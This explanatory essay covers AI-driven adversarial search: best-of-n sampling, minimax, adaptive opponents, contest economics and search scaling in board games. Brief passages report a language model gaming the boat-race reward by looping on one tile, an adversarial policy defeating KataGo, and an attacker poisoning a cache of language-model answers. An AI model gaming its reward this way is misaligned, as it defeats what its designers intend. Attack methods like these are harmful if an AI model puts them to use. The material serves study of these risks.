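# Adversarial search with AI: why competition rewards it and what risks follow

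## Search, scores and opponents

Adversarial search with AI means using an AI system to search many possible plans, messages, programs or bids for the one that does best against an opponent. The phrase comes from game-playing. A chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, then plays the move that holds up best. Language models, which are programs that learn to continue or answer text from large amounts of it, have extended this procedure well beyond board games because they can produce candidates for almost anything people write down. In war, commerce, politics and computer security, whoever finds the better candidate gains an advantage.

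Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and wants her landlord to return a $1,000 deposit. She asks a language model for fifty drafts of a letter. A friend who once worked for a letting agency marks each draft out of ten for its chance of getting the money back, and the tenant sends the one with the highest mark. This is a search, which means generating many candidates and keeping the one that scores best. The drafts are the candidates, the friend is the judge, and the marks are the scores. The letter is an output, meaning anything an AI system produces that someone can act on, such as a text, plan, program, design or move. The judge can also be a program, such as software that runs a piece of code and scores it as pass or fail.

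The strength of a search is how far the chosen output scores above a typical candidate. It grows with more candidates or better guidance towards good ones. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring it in bits, by ranking every possible outcome by preference, finding the share that ranks at least as high as the outcome achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the top millionth is worth about 20 bits. The best of fifty drafts falls somewhere around the top 2% of what the model tends to write, which is worth between five and six bits, and each doubling of the number of drafts adds roughly one more. The number of drafts needed therefore grows quickly when candidates are drawn at random. As the essay points out, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near a play of Shakespeare's quality, so a search that strong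 needs guidance.

### Three ways to search

The tenant used best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates, scoring each and keeping the top one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the answer y* as whichever of the candidates y₁ to yₙ has the highest value V(x, yᵢ), where x is the problem and V is the judge. This is close to what the essay *Selection vs Control* calls a filter, which accepts some possibilities and rejects others in one pass. Using only one pass limits its power, and repeating the selection, as evolution does, achieves far more.

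An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions such as opening files and running commands, can apply best-of-n at every step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies this setup, in which one language model proposes several next actions and a second, off-the-shelf model picks one without simulating their outcomes.

Look-ahead search works out what each action would lead to. It branches from the present position into the available moves, from each of those into the possible next steps, and so on, then scores each move by the positions at the ends of its branches. The full tree of a real game is too large to write out, so programs examine part of it and estimate the rest. The same method works without an opponent. A model solving a mathematics problem can propose a step, check the partial result, drop the branches that look hopeless and continue from the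 others.

Training is also a search, over possible values for a neural network's weights. These are the very large number of adjustable values that determine what the network produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. A learning algorithm therefore fits the definition of a searcher in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), because it looks through possible weights for those that score high on an objective. In reinforcement learning, the developer's procedure uses the score to steer the search directly, rewarding desirable outputs and penalising the rest.

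Training changes the model, whereas searching leaves it as it was. After the tenant picks her letter, the next tenant starts again from ordinary drafts. If a developer trained the model on the friend's marks, its ordinary draft might come to resemble what used to be the best of fifty. Developers use both methods together, so that a trained model supplies the candidates and a search at the time of use chooses among them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

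### What repeated attempts buy

A searcher who needs only one success can be almost certain of getting it from a tool that nearly always fails, given enough independent attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. With 500 attempts, it is 99%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

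That result requires independent attempts, each with the same chance p of succeeding at the task, and someone or something to recognise a success.

The first assumption, that attempts are independent, is easy to make without noticing. *LaCache* (2026) applies the formula to an attacker who plants entries in a store of reusable language-model answers, hoping that one of them passes two checks. For one attack, each entry has a 0.42% chance of success, and the formula gives a 19% chance that at least one of fifty succeeds. Simulation matched such predictions closely, but it drew its candidates at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool, so the draws were independent by construction. The close match therefore confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how correlated a real attacker's attempts would be. *LaCache* also notes that planting many entries makes the attacker much easier to spot,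 which the formula leaves out.

The simple calculation can be far off on real tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model made up to 250 separate attempts at each of a set of real software problems. One attempt solved 15.9% of the problems and 250 attempts solved 56%, which let a weaker model beat the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, twenty attempts would have solved about 97% of them. But the model solved some problems often, some rarely and some never, so the average across problems is the wrong number to put into the formula. In the extreme case, a system that always solves one task in 100 and never solves the other 99 averages 1% on a single attempt and still solves only 1% of the tasks after 100 attempts at each.

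Newer systems show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave AI agents four attempts at each of 250 repairs to insecure code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 tasks and failed all four times on 68, so retrying made a difference on only 44. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained more from retrying, with mixed results on 66 tasks. It solved 198 tasks at least once, and adding two other models raised that total to 226.

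Even switching to a second model does not give an independent attempt. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they failed first at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were independent. Every model failed nineteen of the chains on all eight attempts.

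Search also depends on recognising success. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick that attempt out. Where a program can check the answer, as with formal proofs or computer code that has tests, more coverage means more solved problems. Without such a check, coverage can rise while the final answers barely improve. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model improved results at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The attempts nearly always included a right answer, but these methods often failed to select it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the value of best-of-n to how one compares the candidates.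 The tenant's fifty drafts help her only as far as her friend can recognise a good one, and a judge whose errors run in a consistent direction causes worse trouble than one that is merely weak.

More attempts also mean more chances to fail, which is a problem for anyone who needs every attempt to succeed. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but completed none of them all eight times. An Opus model completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. A party looking for one opening would care about how many tasks a model completed at least once, while the bank would care about how many it completed every time.

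### When somebody answers back

So far the friend's mark has stood in for the landlord. But the landlord is an opponent, meaning a party whose interests run against the searcher's and whose response affects the result. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, has terms for this situation. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. The deposit is a zero-sum game as long as it only changes hands, since every dollar the tenant gets comes from the landlord. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the best result, given the other side's choice.

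Say the tenant has narrowed her fifty drafts down to two. One demands the full $1,000. The other asks for $600 and encloses photographs of the clean flat. The landlord can pay what the letter asks or contest it before an arbitrator. These invented figures show what the tenant ends up with:

| The tenant's letter | The landlord pays | The landlord contests |
|---|---|---|
| Demands $1,000 | $1,000 | $300 |
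| Asks for $600, with photographs | $600 | $650 |

Minimax is the rule for choosing a move in such a tree by working backwards from the end. If the tenant demands $1,000, the landlord's best response is to contest, which leaves her with $300. If she asks for $600, the landlord does better to pay, since contesting would cost $650. Minimax values each letter at its worst outcome for her, $300 for the demand and $600 for the modest request, so she sends the modest request. In general, a player takes the move whose worst outcome is the least bad. If she had assumed the landlord was equally likely to pay or contest, she would have sent the demand, because it averages $650 over the two replies and the modest request only $625. Chess programs apply the same backward reasoning to far larger trees.

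Most disputes are not zero-sum. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, so both sides can lose or both can gain. If contesting costs each party $400 in fees, a contest over the $1,000 demand leaves the tenant $100 out of pocket and costs the landlord $700. A settlement at $600 would be better for both, but the landlord still contests the demand because $700 is less than $1,000. Minimax also becomes a poorer guide. Applied to the tenant's figures alone, it values the modest letter at $250, which is what she would keep if the landlord contested. But the landlord would do better to pay $600 than to contest at a cost of $1,050. An opponent in a general-sum game looks after its own interests, which only partly coincide with hurting the other side, so to predict the reply, the tenant has to know what the landlord wants.

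Real opponents are harder still. In military planning, the subject of Kott and Ownby's *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015), the enemy hides its intentions and plants false signs of them. Kott and Ownby warn against preparing only for the enemy's best move in theory, since habit, doctrine and psychology can make a different move more likely. They also describe a battle planner, CADET, that accounts for the enemy without searching. For each action, it looks up a likely enemy reaction in a store of expert rules, then a counteraction, and it never compares alternative moves. In a blind comparison, nine officers graded its plans about the same as those of human staff, 4.2 against 4.4 on a ten-point scale. Kott and Ownby call the apparent foresight in these plans largely an illusion, because CADET filled in the details of a strategy that a human had already chosen. Skilled-looking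 play against an opponent is therefore weak evidence that a search produced it.

AI safety research classifies the harm that a search can cause by where it starts. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An accident is harm that a system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which are harms that arise between several people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's conduct or one system's alignment. They expect many real cases to mix these kinds.

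A mathematics problem stays the same however many attempts a model makes at it, but an opponent can respond and become more wary. A landlord who receives a tenant's letter, for example, may take advice, perhaps ask a language model for fifty replies, and read the tenant's next letter with more suspicion.

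## What makes a target adversarial

A target is adversarial when the result depends on another party's response, that party's interests conflict with the searcher's, and the party can adapt. A party can adapt if the searcher's earlier actions can change how it responds to the same output. The tenant's landlord meets all three conditions, because the landlord decides whether to pay, loses what the tenant gains, and grows warier with each letter.

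If any one of these conditions is missing, the tenant has a different problem. Suppose a deposit scheme holds the $1,000 and releases it to any tenant who files proof of the last month's rent. The landlord may still want to keep the money, but the landlord's response no longer affects whether she gets it. She only has to meet a published standard, and once she does, further drafts gain her nothing.

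Suppose instead that she is writing to a former flatmate to agree on what to tell the landlord. The flatmate paid half the deposit and wants it back too. The flatmate's reply matters and may change over time, but because the two want the same thing, her best letter is the clearest one.

Finally, suppose the landlord is a large company whose software pays every claim that cites a certain clause and contests all the others. The company wants to keep the money, and the software's response determines the outcome, but the company is a fixed opponent because that response never changes. A search has to find the clause only once, and later tenants can copy a letter that worked until somebody rewrites the software. An adaptive opponent would stop paying after a few such letters.

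Research on online learning, in which a program makes a series of choices and learns from each result, makes a similar distinction. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, call an adversary oblivious if it ignores the player's actions, as in weather prediction, and adaptive if it can react to them, as other traders in a stock market do. They grade the cases in between by memory, the number of the player's past moves that can affect the next payoff.

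Hindsight is unreliable when the target remembers a player's past actions, because a different choice would also have changed later payoffs. In one example, each round's payoff depends on the player's current action and the previous two. If the previous two match, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If they differ, the player earns 0 either way. A player who chooses A in every round therefore earns ½ each time. Looking back, B seems to offer 1 in every round, since each round followed two As. But a player who had always chosen B would also have earned ½ each time, because each round would have followed two Bs.

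*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret to deal with this. Policy regret compares the player's total with what a single action would have earned if the adversary had been responding to that action all along. The paper proved that if the adversary's memory is unlimited, no learning method can guarantee that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. For the tenant, this means that the landlord's old replies are weak evidence of how a new style of letter would have fared.

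### Friends, foes and slot machines

A searcher often cannot see what the other party wants. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) avoid this problem by classifying an environment by how it reacts to the player's strategy. Their main example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In each round, the bandit secretly places a reward behind one lever, and the player wins by pulling that lever.

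Each bandit starts with the same habit, placing the reward behind arm 1 in 40% of rounds and behind arm 2 in 60%. A number β sets how it departs from that habit. With β at zero, the bandit is indifferent and keeps to the habit whatever the player does. A positive β makes it friendly, so it moves the reward towards the arm the player favours. A negative β makes it adversarial, so it moves the reward away, and a larger number in either direction means a stronger reaction. The chance that the reward is behind arm z is

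P(z) = Q(z) × e^(βU(z)) / N

where Q(z) is the habitual chance, U(z) is the player's chance of winning if the reward is there, and N scales the two results so that they add up to 1. Say the player always pulls arm 1 and β is −2. The weight on arm 1 drops from 0.4 to 0.4 × e⁻², or 0.054, while arm 2 keeps its 0.6. The bandit now places the reward behind arm 1 only about 8% of the time.

Ortega and Legg ran two strategies for 1,000 rounds against each of four bandits. One strategy flipped a fair coin before every pull. The other pulled arm 1 500 times and then arm 2 500 times. Their formula implies these average rewards per round:

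| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Predictable pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Both strategies pull each arm about half the time, so the differences come from predictability alone. Being predictable helps when the bandit is a friend and hurts when it is a foe. Choosing by coin flip earns the same with every bandit, because the bandit can't predict the choice. A searcher who always sends the top-scoring output is likewise predictable to anyone who can run the same search.

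The bandits know the player's strategy because Ortega and Legg built them that way, so the experiment illustrates their definition but isn't evidence of how real opponents behave. Ortega and Legg also suggest that a player can detect a reactive environment from data by checking whether the environment's moves carry information about the player's strategy beyond what the player's own move reveals. If they do, the environment must be able to anticipate the player. But the check takes many rounds, and Ortega and Legg note that learning over many rounds needs extra assumptions, such as that the environment stays the same throughout. A clever opponent has a strong incentive to change its behavior between rounds.

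*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already made this contrast a task for learning programs. An agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the third, chance determines which box holds the reward. The best policy is to stick to one box with the friend and choose at random against the foe.

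A learning program called A2C came close to the best possible result in all three rooms. Another, Rainbow, dealt with the foe by walking into a wall until the random moves built into its training pushed it left or right. This worked until the training schedule cut random moves to 1%, making Rainbow almost predictable again. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) recasts the task as a defender guessing which of two targets an attacker will choose, and reports that ordinary Q-learning, the family of methods Rainbow belongs to, falls short of the best result.

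Language models do fairly well on a text version. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the rewards. The models scored between 22 and 38 out of a maximum of about 40. Because each score covers the whole environment, it does not show whether a model had worked out that one room contained a foe.

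### An opponent that picks the cases

In the bandit experiment, the opponent reacts to the player, but an opponent can also look for the player's mistakes. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this adversarial optimisation. It can happen when a victim doesn't fully understand how an opponent can influence the system they share. The opponent uses a model of the victim to select cases where the victim's own model performs badly or where the victim's choice serves the opponent. Manheim's examples include a chess program that learns which openings its opponent handles worst, and traders who start a price movement to lure others into buying.

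His formal model works roughly like a used-car sale. The buyer wants a sound car but sees only an inspection score, which is the car's true quality plus a random error. The error is small for some cars and large for others, and only the seller knows which. The seller wants to get rid of bad cars, so he offers cars with low scores and large errors, and the buyer takes the one with the highest score. The cars offered therefore tend to be poor, and their large errors make the highest score a weak guide to which is best. Looking through more of the seller's cars would not help the buyer much.

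In a second model, the opponent exploits how the victim selects among states of the world. The victim ranks states by its own goal plus some irrelevant quantity X, and the opponent tries to raise the product of the opponent's goal and X. This would not help the opponent if X were negative as often as positive. But the victim favours states with high totals, in which X tends to be positive, and in those states a higher product does serve the opponent's goal. Manheim gives Enron, the American energy company, as a real example of exploiting a known procedure. Electricity markets set prices with a known calculation, and an owner of power plants or lines could time maintenance so that the calculation produced prices in its favour. Manheim notes that this was legal.

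Manheim lists five ways that systems can fail because of one another. Adversarial optimisation is one, but two of the others need no opponent. In accidental steering, several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. Strong search by several parties can therefore do damage even when none of them has an adversarial target.

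The remaining two do involve an opponent. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hiding true evidence from it. Goal co-option means taking control of the computer system the victim runs on or relies on, and changing its objective, data or outputs.

### Other uses of the word

Textbook adversarial search, as used in chess programs, usually assumes an opponent that plays as well as possible. A search against a particular opponent can instead use how that opponent actually plays, which can produce very different results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. When KataGo looks ahead during training, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, whereas the attacking program used KataGo's network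 to predict KataGo's moves.

The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateur players could still beat the attacker, because it had learned to exploit KataGo's blunders without learning to play Go well.

KataGo did not learn between games, so it was a fixed opponent. The first attack tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes and searched for another attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and won all 1,048 games against the repaired version playing without lookahead. When people repair a program between attacks, the program and its maintainers together form an adaptive opponent. An experiment on an unchanging program measures what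 a search can find before anyone repairs the program in response.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The term doesn't imply that anyone responds to the attack. For example, an altered message might get past an email filter that nobody updates, in which case the target is fixed. The target is adversarial if the filter's owners retrain it every week on the messages that got through.

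Stress-testing can use the same search, but the person who finds the weakness wants to fix it. A company that looks for messages that defeat its own filter has no opponent during that search, although it expects to meet one later. Ortega and Legg point out that a designer can also invent an opponent. For example, an agent trained in a simulator could assume that the real world differs from the simulation in a hostile way, and prepare for it. The designer then has to judge how hostile the imaginary opponent should be. When Ortega and Legg let an environment relabel the data for a program that sorts points into two classes, a mildly hostile environment moved the labels near the program's dividing line, while a very hostile one flipped them. A designer who prepares only for flipped labels may be preparing for conditions that don't occur in the real world.

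A system can also game a measure that nobody defends. The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives an agent 3 points each time it enters certain tiles in the right direction. The designer wants the agent to complete laps, but it can score as much by stepping back and forth on one tile. Çağatan and Zhao found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into such a loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track. The loop hurts the designer, but no opponent on the track responds to the agent, so the target is not adversarial.

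The boat race is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they select for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which fails because height is only partly related to skill. Most versions of the law don't involve an opponent. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes an adversarial version, in which adversaries try to game the chosen measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses the term "adversarial" for a trained system that actively manipulates the measure used to score it, which would make the judge an unintended opponent.

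From here on, an adversarial target is one that meets all three conditions, and adversarial search is search aimed at one. Attacks on frozen programs and tests of one's own system count as evidence about what such a search could find.

### Hard cases

In peacetime, wind and traffic affect whether a bridge stands, and drivers even change their routes because of it, but none of them gains from its collapse. An engineer who designs for the worst imaginable storm is stress-testing. In a war, an enemy may study the same bridge's design to find the best place to put explosives, which makes keeping it standing an adversarial target.

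A court brief meets the definition because the opposing lawyer reads it, wants it to fail and can answer it. To beat that lawyer, the brief has to persuade the court, which is supposed to be neutral. The last brief before a decision gets no reply, but it still has an opponent, who may have anticipated its arguments in earlier filings.

Whether a software patch faces adversaries depends on the fault it fixes. A patch for a program that crashes on 29 February is finished when the crashes stop, but attackers can study a patch for a security hole and look for a way around it.

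An evolving virus is harder to classify as an adversarial target because it has no goals. But a drug favours the variants that escape it, so the virus population changes in a way that hurts the drug's makers. *ADIOS* (Towers, Kalisz and colleagues, 2024) treats antibody design as a zero-sum game for this reason. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a virus and helps to neutralise it. In the paper's simulation, each generation of the virus produces 15 copies with random mutations, and the next generation tends to come from the copies that best evade the antibody while still attaching to human cells. *ADIOS* scores each candidate antibody by its average performance over the generations that follow, rather than only against the current virus.

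Antibodies chosen this way remained more effective over 100 simulated generations. They also steered the virus towards variants that other antibodies could bind more easily. Towers and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because their models of binding and evolution are simplified. The virus can reasonably be called adversarial if "interests" covers the direction in which selection pushes it, much as Ortega and Legg judge a bandit by its reactions. Unlike a human opponent, though, the virus has no foresight. It adapts to the antibody it currently faces, so a designer can steer it towards variants that are easier to bind.

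Job applications are hard to classify, because the target is barely adversarial in any one application but much more so across a whole job market. The employer wants a capable employee and a capable applicant wants the job, so their interests agree until the applicant starts to exaggerate. The other applicants lose if she is hired, but they never see her letter and cannot respond to it. Over years, however, applicants respond collectively. If everyone uses a language model to polish their letters, a polished letter stops standing out.

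In advertising, a rival firm that responds with its own advertisement is plainly an opponent, but the customer may or may not be. The same advertisement can help someone who needs the product and hurt someone who will regret buying it, and both may learn to ignore the next one. A search that scores advertisements by sales counts both purchases as successes.

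## Why rivals keep paying for more search

The tenant now needs a new flat. One letting agency takes on any applicant whose letter meets its published standard. This gives her a fixed goal, one whose standard doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Suppose 2% of the drafts her language model writes would qualify. Fifty drafts give her a 64% chance of at least one qualifying letter, and 200 drafts raise that to 98%. Another 200 would add less than two percentage points, so she has little reason to pay for them.

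A second landlord has one flat and two applicants, and will choose whoever sends the better letter. The tenant now has a relative goal, which she can meet only by doing better than a rival. Suppose both applicants use the same language model, and the landlord ranks drafts exactly as they do. If each writes 200 drafts, the best of the 400 is equally likely to be hers or his. If she writes 400 to his 200, she has a two-thirds chance of having the best one, because 400 of the 600 drafts are hers. But if he then writes 400 as well, her chance falls back to one half, and she has paid for twice as many drafts. She can't safely stop at any number of drafts, because the letter she has to beat improves as he searches more.

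### A contest for a fixed prize

If the tenant writes x₁ drafts and her rival writes x₂, her chance of winning is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Economists call a contest with this formula a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Both sides pay for their searches but only one gets the prize.

Let V be the value of the prize and c the cost of one draft. Her average profit is then

V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c × x₁

One more draft raises her chance of winning by about x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². She should keep adding drafts until the value of that increase equals the cost of the draft:

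V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c

Two equal rivals write the same number of drafts, x. The left side of the equation then becomes V × x/(2x)², or V/(4x), so each side spends cx = V/4, a quarter of the prize's value.

Suppose the flat is worth 100 to each applicant and a draft costs 1. If each writes 25 drafts, each wins half the time and makes an average profit of 25. Neither can raise their profit by changing only their own number of drafts. If the tenant cut back to 15, she would save 10, but her chance of winning would drop to 37.5% and her average profit to 22.5. If she wrote 40, she would win 61.5% of the time, but her average profit would drop to 21.5.

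Now suppose drafts become ten times cheaper for both. Each applicant writes 250 of them, spends 25 as before and still wins half the time. The saving disappears into extra search. The same reasoning gives the results for other cases:

| Case | Each side spends | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, drafts cost 1 | 25 | 50% each | 25 each |
| Two rivals, drafts cost 0.1 | 25 | 50% each | 25 each |
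| Drafts cost one rival 0.1 and the other 1 | 8 | 91% and 9% | 83 and 1 |
| Ten rivals, drafts cost 1 | 9 | 10% each | 1 each |
| Two rivals toss a coin instead | 0 | 50% each | 50 each |

The third row shows why rivals buy cheaper search even though it ends up helping neither side. Whoever gets it first does very well, and the other side then has to buy it to recover. The fourth row shows that waste grows with the number of rivals, since ten applicants together spend 90 competing for a flat worth 100.

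These figures assume that the rivals have equal costs (except in the third row), value the prize equally and care only about their average profit. They also assume that the prize stays the same size however much the rivals search, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total search. That last assumption holds for best-of-n if both sides draw independently from the same pool of candidates and the judge makes no mistakes. An applicant with a better language model, however, draws from a better pool and can win with fewer drafts.

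Whether the spending is wasted depends mostly on whether the prize is fixed. The applicants' extra drafts only change who gets the flat, but if two companies are racing to patent a drug and the extra search produces a better one, patients benefit.

### Beating a rival without serving anyone better

Even when a job has an obvious best solution, the way to beat a rival can differ from the way to do the job well. *Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) takes problems that a single player solves by getting the best average result and gives them to two players who each want only to outdo the other.

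In the simplest case, a user sends the same query to two search engines and prefers whichever ranks the desired page higher. Say there are ten pages and the user is equally likely to want any of them. The first engine lists them in order from 1 to 10. Its rival lists pages 2 to 10 in order, then page 1. The rival now ranks nine of the ten pages one place higher and wins 90% of users. But users gain nothing on average, because nine in ten scroll one place less and the tenth scrolls nine places further. The desired page's average position is 5.5 in both lists.

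The first engine can use the same trick, moving page 2 to the bottom of the rival's list, and win back nine users in ten. After ten such moves, the pages are back in their original order. Each move beat the previous list without improving the average. If some pages are slightly more popular than others, listing them by popularity is the single best order for users. The trick still beats that order nearly 90% of the time, even though it serves users slightly worse.

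A search engine can guarantee itself at least half of the users on average by choosing its ranking at random in the right proportions. Users can also gain from the rivalry. Immorlica and colleagues point out that someone who looks at both lists can use whichever one ranks the desired page higher. In the ten-page example, this improves the page's average position from 5.5 to 4.6.

Such tricks work less well in other problems. When two employers interview candidates one at a time and each wants the better hire, some strategy beats the standard hiring rule at least 51% of the time, but none beats it more than 82% of the time. For looking up an item in a sorted list, the best strategy scores 5/8 against the standard method, counting ties as half. But a driver who always takes the route with the shortest average time can lose a race almost every time. If one road always takes 10 minutes, and another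 takes 9 minutes on 99 days out of 100 and 200 minutes on the other day, the second road is slower on average, at almost 11 minutes, but wins 99% of the races. A relative goal can therefore favour an output that usually wins narrowly but occasionally fails badly.

Customers may also reward a lead out of proportion to its size. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, scored seven language models on 500 factual questions, then simulated ten users who chose among the models and came to favour those that had answered them correctly. Qwen3 scored 60 and the runner-up, Kimi K2.5, scored 43. If traffic had been proportional to the scores, Qwen3 would have received 29% of the questions. It received 58% when it was in the market from the start, but only 36% when it entered halfway through. Ten simulated users are a weak basis for predicting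 real markets, but the result illustrates a plausible reason to pay for search early, since the same model received more questions when it entered sooner.

### What extra search buys in games

The contest formula assumes that doubling the search doubles the odds of winning. Researchers can test this in board games by varying the search and counting the wins. They usually report strength as an Elo rating, which predicts results between players. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

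For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He saved 2,800 versions of them and played these against one another, 1,024 games per pair. Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much computing in training added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice as much computing as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the time.

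That is close to the tenant's chance of winning when she writes twice as many drafts as her rival. Jones compares his result to a toy model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number wins. Doubling the draws in that model also gives a two-thirds chance of winning. He speculates that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its computing, but says that on his evidence the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago.

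More computing can make a player stronger, whether it is used for training before a game or for search during it. In Hex, Jones found that with each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search at each move. A rival who cannot afford a long training run can therefore make up some of the difference by searching more during play.

In chess, more search during play improves results, but with diminishing returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days and then tested it against Stockfish, an established chess program, using different amounts of search. The network scored 1,658 Elo without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000, which takes an estimated five seconds or less. Each tenfold increase in search added fewer Elo points than the one before.

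Diminishing returns reduce what rivals should spend, and the contest formula can be adjusted to show by how much. If a tenfold increase in search adds k Elo points, the odds of winning are (x₁/x₂)^(k/400), and equal rivals each spend k/400 of V/4. At 400 points, this is the original contest. The table applies the formula to the ratings from the Hex and chess experiments, and to one in Stratego:

| Game and increase in computing | Elo gained | Expected score against the weaker setting | Spending per side on a prize of 100 |
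|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, ten times the training | 500 | 95% | 31 |
| Chess, from 100 to 1,000 searches | 469 | 94% | 29 |
| Chess, from 1,000 to 10,000 searches | 189 | 75% | 12 |
| Chess, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 69% | 9 |
| Stratego, about 300 times the computing per move | 123 | 67% | 3 |

The chess scores are inferred from the ratings, since Braun did not play the program against itself at different settings. Even so, they weaken the claim that rivals always spend whatever they save from cheaper search on more search. In the upper range of the chess results, a tenfold fall in the price of search would lead two equal rivals to spend about a quarter less, while still searching roughly seven times as much.

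More computing also stops helping once a player reaches perfect play, as Jones's best networks did on boards up to nine by nine. The training needed to reach perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size. A contest whose rules and options keep changing may never get near such a limit.

Stratego is closer to war and commerce because players hide information from each other. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program called Ataraxos that makes many guesses about the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves under those guesses and adjusts its choice. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness and knew that the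 program would not adapt to him.

Most of that strength came from training. The Stratego network was rated 2,095 without search, and searching for about 1.26 seconds per move on a high-end chip raised its rating to 2,218. In Barrage, a shorter version of the game, Niemeijer lost 26–21 (3 draws) to the program without search, then 31–14 (5 draws) to the version with search. The wider margin is more impressive because he had already played 50 games against a similar style, though 50 games leave a lot of room for luck.

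More search can also make a player worse. Ataraxos tests its moves by playing them out with its own network on both sides, and a penalty keeps its final choice close to what the network would have done without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 for the same 300-fold increase in computing, far below play with no search. The search had found moves that exploited quirks of its own network and failed against other opponents. A player with a poor model of its opponent can therefore get worse results by spending more on search, and would do better to spend the money on improving the model first.

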